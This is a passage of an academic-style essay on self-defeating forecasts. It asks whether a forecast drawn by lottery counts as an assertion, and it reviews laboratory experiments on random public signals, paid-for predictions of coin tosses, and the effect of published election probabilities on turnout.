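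A forecast chosen by coin flip can still be a proper assertion. If a forecaster knows that depositors will obey her, she also knows that her forecast of a run will come true, so announcing it meets even the knowledge norm, which requires speakers to assert only what they know. In the original town, "The bridge will jam" is improper because it is false, however the announcer chose it.

Williamson's norm forbids a forecast that is only 99 percent likely to come true. In his example, it is wrong to tell someone that her ticket in a large lottery didn't win merely because that is very probable, though several philosophers dispute this. Publishing a probability avoids this problem, because a forecaster can know that the chance of a jam is 62 percent without knowing whether there will be one, but the number must be correct. In the bus town, a forecaster who draws 49 percent and announces it as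 the chance of a jam says something false, because the chance is 80 percent once she announces it.

On other accounts, whether a speaker asserts something depends on what she wants the hearer to think. For Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, to assert something is to express a belief in it and an intention that the hearer believe it too. A speaker expresses a belief when she intends the hearer to take her words as a reason to think she holds it. An announcer who secretly tosses a coin to choose her forecast intends this, so she makes an insincere assertion. An announcer who has just shown listeners the coin can't expect them to infer her beliefs from the result, so she doesn't assert that the bridge will jam, just as an actor doesn't assert his lines.

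Milić (2015) argues in *Asserting as Commitment to Knowing* that committing oneself to knowing something counts as asserting it. Similarly, on this view, the station commits itself to knowing there will be a jam if it presents "jam" as an ordinary forecast, but not if it explains that it chose the word by tossing a coin.

A disclosed draw isn't a conjecture either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes John Turri's ranking of speech acts by how much credibility they require. Conjecture requires less than assertion, but a fair coin gives "jam" no more credibility than "clear".

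A forecast chosen by lottery is closer to a sample from a stated distribution than to an assertion about what will happen. Suppose the station says it draws "jam" 62 percent of the time and today's draw is "jam". Both statements can be true even if the bridge stays clear, because neither is about what the bridge will do. Statisticians use samples like this to test forecasts. In one definition that Perdomo uses, a forecaster passes a set of tests if they give the same average results for real outcomes as for outcomes simulated from her announced probabilities. Someone who simulates a jam doesn't assert that there will be one. A driver who already knows the 62 percent learns nothing about the bridge from the draw, and a driver who doesn't would learn more from the number.

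## How people respond to random forecasts and to published probabilities

A driver who knows that a forecast was picked by coin toss has no reason to act on it unless she expects others to. Economists have tested this in the laboratory by showing people announcements they know are random, usually in games where everyone gains by doing the same thing. Most of the evidence here on published probabilities comes from election forecasts.

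### A forecast chosen by rolling a die

Siebert and Yang (2020) ran the experiment closest to the lottery remedy, which they report in *Coordination Problems Triggered by Sunspots in the Laboratory*. They put 87 people, mostly students, into 29 groups of three, and each group played the same game for 40 rounds. In each round, every player chose A or B. B always paid 7 euros. A paid 12 euros if both other members also chose A, and nothing otherwise. Each player received the payoff from one randomly selected round, plus 3 euros for turning up.

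The group does best if all three choose A, but B is safe. A player who cares only about her average payoff should choose A only if she thinks there is more than a 7/12 chance (about 58 percent) that both others will choose A. "All A" and "all B" are both Nash equilibria, so a meaningless announcement could tip a group toward either.

In 22 of the groups, players saw a forecast before each round, either "the majority will choose strategy A" or "the majority will choose strategy B". They watched a video of the die roll that determined which forecast they got, and the instructions explained the rule. In ten of these groups, the two forecasts were equally likely. In the other 12, five of the die's six numbers produced the B forecast. Seven groups played without forecasts.

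The first roll produced a B forecast for every group that had forecasts. The table shows the choices that followed and the pattern each group had settled into by the last ten rounds.

| | No forecast | Even odds | B on five numbers of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who chose A in round 1 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 19 of 36 (53%) |
| Groups that settled on A | 6 of 7 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 12 |
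| Groups that settled on B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Groups that followed the die | n/a | 0 | 4 |
| Groups that didn't settle | 1 | 2 | 1 |

So a die roll that everyone knew to be meaningless led many people to avoid A. If the forecast had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 76 and 37 percent would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments (p = 0.01). The gap between 76 and 53 percent is weaker evidence (p = 0.098).

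The formula for the matching odds assumes that people respond to the forecast that is drawn, not to the odds of drawing it. The two groups with forecasts saw the same B forecast under different odds, and 37 percent of one group and 53 percent of the other chose A. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five, so the first round doesn't settle whether the assumption holds.

A forecast can make people more likely to do what it predicts and still be false. In 12 groups, the die favored B, and the players read that the majority would choose B. None of these groups was unanimous in the first round, and 19 players chose A, so seven groups must have had two A players and five must have had one. The forecast was therefore false in seven of the 12 groups.

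The forecasts had less effect over the whole game. All three players chose A in 76 percent of rounds without forecasts, 64 percent with the even die and 54 percent with the die that favored B. Neither die's share differs significantly from the 76 percent. After B forecasts alone, the shares were 51 percent with the even die and 45 percent with the other (p = 0.08 and 0.06). If the even die produced about as many A forecasts as B forecasts, all three players must have chosen A after about 77 percent of its A forecasts, 26 percentage points more than after its B forecasts.

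When the die favored B, four of 12 groups came to follow it exactly, but none of the ten groups did when the odds were even. This is surprising because following the biased die pays only 7.83 euros a round on average, compared with 9.50 for the even die and 12 for always choosing A. Siebert and Yang suggest that following the biased die is less risky, because a group that does so plays the safe option in five rounds out of six and its members seldom depend on one another. They may be right, but the explanation rests on four groups. They report p = 0.08 for a related comparison, and a Fisher test on the group counts above gives about 0.10.

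Siebert and Yang also conclude that random forecasts lead groups to settle on B in the long run, with p = 0.054 for each kind of die. The counts don't support this. Among the groups that settled on A or B, two of eight chose B with the even die, compared with none of six without forecasts (Fisher test, p of about 0.47). With the biased die, one of seven chose B, which is no evidence of an effect. They also ran a session with a die that favored A, saw no effect, and left it out of the analysis. The experiment provides little evidence about where people end up, though it is good evidence that a disclosed lottery can change what they do at first.

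### When a meaningless signal works

A signal that everyone sees can have a much stronger effect when following it doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) reports an experiment with 288 students in which two players each picked a whole number from 0 to 100. Each earned 200 points minus one-fiftieth of the square of the difference between their numbers. Any matching pair earned both players the full 200, but 50 was the safest choice because a player who picked it could lose at most 50 points, while a player who picked 0 could lose all 200.

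Players belonged to groups of six and changed partners within the group over 80 rounds. In six groups, players saw no signal, and all six groups settled on 50. In another six groups, both partners saw the same signal before choosing, a random number that was either 0 or 100. All six came to pick whichever number appeared, typically within five rounds. Nobody had trained them to do this, and they had answered questions checking that they understood the signal didn't affect their payoffs.

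The effect mostly vanished when each player got a private signal. When partners' signals matched 62.5 percent of the time, all six groups went back to 50. When they matched 90.5 percent of the time, three groups settled on 50, but two settled on numbers near 10 or 90, depending on the signal, even though players should in theory ignore private signals. When players had both a public and a private signal, only five of 12 groups fully followed the public one.

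These results are a problem for a forecaster who wants to send each person a separate draw, as the bar's website does. The people studied followed a random signal because they could count on others having seen it too.

People must also agree on what a random forecast means. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up markets with two possible equilibrium prices, one high and one low, and announced forecasts of high or low prices that contained no information about the market. Prices always followed the announcements in call markets, where traders couldn't see one another's bids. In double auctions, where they could, prices followed only occasionally, in four auctions out of nine according to Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012) in an earlier version of *The Power of Sunspots*. They also report that Duffy and Fisher first trained their traders to connect the words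 with prices, and that forecasts of "sunshine" and "rain" had no effect without such training.

A radio station that announces "jam" or "clear" does not have that difficulty. But traders in a double auction, and drivers who can see the traffic on their phones, have better information than the announcement.

People may also follow a signal into an outcome that is worse for everyone. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) uses a model economy in which firms are more productive when other firms employ more workers. After a randomly generated announcement that high or low employment was forecast, each participant predicted average employment at the other firms. Each firm employs 16 workers and earns 8 units of profit if everyone expects high employment, but employs 6.25 workers and earns about 3.1 units if everyone expects low employment.

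Participants often followed the announcements, even those that cost them more than half their profit. Their forecasts were closer to the announced outcome when the experimenters paid them for accuracy rather than for profits. Some economies stayed at high or low employment whatever the announcement.

Random announcements can disrupt people's behavior without coordinating it. Siebert and Yang cite an experiment by Beugnot and colleagues in which the random announcement was "work" or "strike" and the better outcome was also the safer one. The groups didn't learn to follow the announcement, but it kept 27 percent of participants from coordinating on the better outcome.

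### Paying to read a random message

In *Sunspots in Global Games*, Heinemann and Moradi (2018) charged participants for a random signal, which shows who wanted it. The 176 participants played in 22 groups of eight. The safe option, A, paid 33 points. The risky option, B, paid 58 if enough members of the group chose it and 8 otherwise, and the number required varied between situations. The game is a simple model of a currency attack, which succeeds only if enough speculators join. Before choosing, a player could pay one point to read a message, either "choose A" or "choose B". Everyone knew that the message was chosen at random with equal odds and that all who paid would see the same one.

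Players mostly ignored the message when the required number was very low or very high. In between, they were unsure what the others would do. In seven of the 22 groups, buying the message and obeying it was the most likely choice at some stage of the game, for some range of required numbers or of players' private estimates of them.

Players bought and followed the message in about 10 percent of decisions, falling from 15 percent in the first three rounds to 7.5 percent in the last three. They also guessed how many members of their group would read it. From these guesses, Heinemann and Moradi estimate that players expected 1.79 followers on average, when there were 0.87. That fits the explanation that people follow a meaningless message because they fear that others will. It also suggests that some of the effect is a mistake that experience could correct, although the correction was slow in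 this experiment, where players didn't learn directly how many others had read the message.

### Predictions of coin tosses

Betting on a coin toss requires no coordination with other people. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, asked 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five tosses. The students supplied the coins, the experimenters changed the coin twice, and a different volunteer made each toss. Each participant had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss, and could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting or open it for free afterwards.

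In each round, about half the envelopes contained "heads" and half "tails". The researchers distributed the predictions so that some participants would see an unbroken run of correct ones however the coins fell. They didn't tell participants who had made the predictions or how.

Powdthavee and Riyanto excluded the 55 people who bought a prediction before the first toss and followed the other 323. After one correct prediction, about 9 percent of them bought the next one. After four correct predictions in a row, 43 percent did, but that is at most ten people, because only 23 participants in the whole experiment saw four in a row. Among those whose predictions had alternated between right and wrong, between 1 and 4 percent bought the next one. Buyers usually trusted the predictions, and over the last four rounds they bet as predicted after 70 of 88 purchases.

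These people knew that the coin was fair, but they didn't know that the predictions were also random. *When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) replicated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore and tested whether telling people the predictions were random makes a difference. After four correct predictions, 36 percent of the students who had been told nothing about the method bought the fifth, compared with 16 percent of those who had seen a diagram of how the researchers assigned the predictions.

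Disclosure seems to have weakened the effect, but the groups were very small. Only 44 people in the experiment saw four correct predictions, and the percentages are consistent with four buyers out of 11 without disclosure and two out of 12 with it. After three correct predictions, 27 percent bought without disclosure and 12 percent with it. When the 10 tokens went to a charity, 90 percent of those who saw four correct predictions paid, and 45.5 percent still paid after seeing the diagram. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people hoped a good deed would keep their luck going.

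This suggests that a disclosed lottery may keep some of its influence even where coordination plays no part. But that influence depended on a run of successes, and the radio station's draws are always false. In the replication, people who had seen three wrong predictions and then bought the fourth tended to bet against it, though the evidence is thin and the pattern didn't appear in every round.

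### Election forecasts and turnout

A published probability of winning can affect people differently from a projected vote share based on the same polls. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, compared the two in a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans. People who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win than people who saw the candidate's expected vote share. About one in ten mistook the chance of winning for a vote share.

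In a second study, participants played a simulated election game in which voting cost them something. They voted less as the published chance of winning moved away from 50 percent. The researchers detected no similar effect from projected vote shares.

A small lead in the polls can mean a large chance of winning. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) gives the example of a candidate with 52 percent in the polls and a standard error of two points. This is conventionally called a statistical tie, yet her chance of winning the popular vote is 84 percent. Someone deciding whether to spend an hour voting could easily find "a statistical tie" a stronger reason to vote than "an 84 percent chance", even if they understood both perfectly.

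The forecaster Nate Silver said that none of the study's evidence supported its claims, and that its experiment showed that people are underconfident when they see probabilities. Gelman looked in the paper for evidence of underconfidence and found none. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that the format changes beliefs but did not agree that it lowers turnout. In one of their studies, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 guessed that she would get 60.5 percent of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6 percent. People who saw the vote forecast underestimated her chance of winning.

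Urminsky and Shen pooled four studies with 854 participants and found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote (p = 0.13). The researchers who ran the voting game replied that 93 percent of respondents in their own survey had also said they would vote, which leaves little room for any effect to appear. They said this was why their game charged players to vote. Gelman thinks the null result is too noisy to mean much and says he doesn't know whether forecasts can swing an election. That seems fair, because a game with a small stake can show that people react to a published probability, but not how strongly they would react in a presidential election, where many have decided whether to vote long before they see a forecast.

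The evidence from real elections is only suggestive. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, Americans who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percent less likely to vote than those who expected a close race, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. An exit poll is closer to a definite forecast, such as "she will win", than to a probability, such as "she has an 84 percent chance".

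They also describe an accident on election night in 2018, when the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House. Odds on a betting market rose above 50 percent, and government bond yields rose slightly. The forecast may have influenced traders, but they could also see the partial counts themselves.

### Is the reaction smooth, and is it an average?

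For a forecaster who wants to publish a correct probability, the size of the reaction matters as well as its shape. Suppose that publishing the 84 percent chance that Gelman's candidate will win keeps 2.5 percent of her supporters at home and none of her opponent's. Her expected vote share falls from 52 to about 51.4 percent, and her chance of winning falls to about 75 percent. Even this modest effect on turnout could therefore make an otherwise perfect forecast nine points too high. If the effect grows in proportion to the published probability's distance from 50 percent, the self-consistent forecast is about 77 percent.

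The experiments don't establish that the effect grows so evenly. A general decline in voting as the published probability moves away from 50 percent could be gradual or happen in a few steps. Westwood and colleagues point to research that people think about chances in categories, so they take an 85 percent chance to mean that the candidate will win. If people had different cut-offs between categories, their overall response would still be smooth, but many might share the same cut-off, which would make it abrupt.

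Suppose that supporters of Gelman's candidate ignore any forecast below 80 percent, but 2.5 percent of them stay home if the forecast is 80 or higher. Her chance of winning is 84 percent after a forecast below 80 and 75 percent after a forecast of 80 or higher, so no published number can be correct. But because the reaction is weak, the forecaster can publish a number just below 80 and be only about four points off.

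Turnout doesn't follow the averaging rule, under which the reaction to a published probability is a weighted average of the reactions to "yes" and "no". If "A will win" and "B will win" both keep people at home, then under the rule turnout would be low at every published probability. In the game, voting was highest near even odds. A researcher who measured only the reactions to the two definite forecasts and averaged them would underestimate turnout in close races.

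The rule may work much better for forecasts of the winner than for forecasts of turnout. In the smooth version of the example, A's supporters stay home when the published number is above 50, and B's stay home when it is below. Total turnout then peaks in the middle of the range, but A's share of the vote falls steadily as the number rises. A's chance of winning is about 93 percent if the announcement is 0 and 70 percent if it is 100. The matching lottery for these reactions would draw "A will win" 76 percent of the time, close to the correct published probability of 77 percent.

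This agreement depends on the assumption that only the leader's supporters stay home, and that they do so in proportion to her lead. Westwood and colleagues do argue that forecasts affect the leading candidate's side more. But testing whether the averaging rule holds for a real audience would require showing comparable groups different forecasts, including "she will win", "she will lose" and several probabilities in between, and measuring what each side's supporters do.

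### Audiences that don't want to follow

In the coordination games, a player who expects the others to follow a random signal benefits from following it too. The lottery remedy is meant for audiences like the radio station's drivers, whose reactions make each forecast false. The games show that people will use a die roll to settle on the same choice, but not that drivers would avoid a bridge because of a forecast drawn at random.

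The nearest case is an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with the game of chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. As Arifovic and colleagues describe it, players followed private recommendations if these gave them better payoffs than a Nash equilibrium would. The 2012 version of *The Power of Sunspots* adds that players learned to ignore bad recommendations. Unlike the station's forecast to drivers, these recommendations told each player what to do, and players gained by following the good ones.

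A few people in the other experiments did the opposite of what they had read. Heinemann and Moradi's players paid for the message and then disobeyed it in 2 percent of all decisions. This happened after about one in six purchases, and Heinemann and Moradi attributed it to confusion or curiosity. Powdthavee and Riyanto's buyers bet against the prediction after 18 of 88 purchases. Nobody in those experiments could gain by making a forecast false, so neither figure measures how a contrarian audience would respond.

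A direct test would use a market-entry game, in which entering is worthwhile only if few enough others enter. A hundred players could choose between driving and taking the train after seeing a random forecast of "jam" or "clear". Some would know the forecast was drawn by lottery, and others would believe it was an expert's judgment. None of the experiments described here does this, so they don't show whether the remedy would still work if people knew about the lottery.

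If people overestimate how many others obey a forecast, their response could make it come true. Suppose driving is worthwhile only if fewer than half of 100 players drive, and ten of them simply obey the forecast. If the other 90 knew this, they would offset those ten, and 50 players would drive after either forecast. But Heinemann and Moradi's players thought there were about twice as many followers as there were. If the 90 believe that 20 people stay home after "jam", they will expect 50 of the remaining 80 to drive. Each of the 90 then drives with probability 5/8, which puts about 56 cars on the road. After "clear", the same mistake puts about 44 on the road.

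If the chance of a jam equals the share who drive, the bridge jams 56 percent of the time after "jam" and 44 percent after "clear". The matching lottery is still a fair coin, but its forecasts now come true 56 percent of the time. Players would be as eager to avoid the crowd as before, but the random forecasts would be weakly self-fulfilling because players overestimate how many others follow them.
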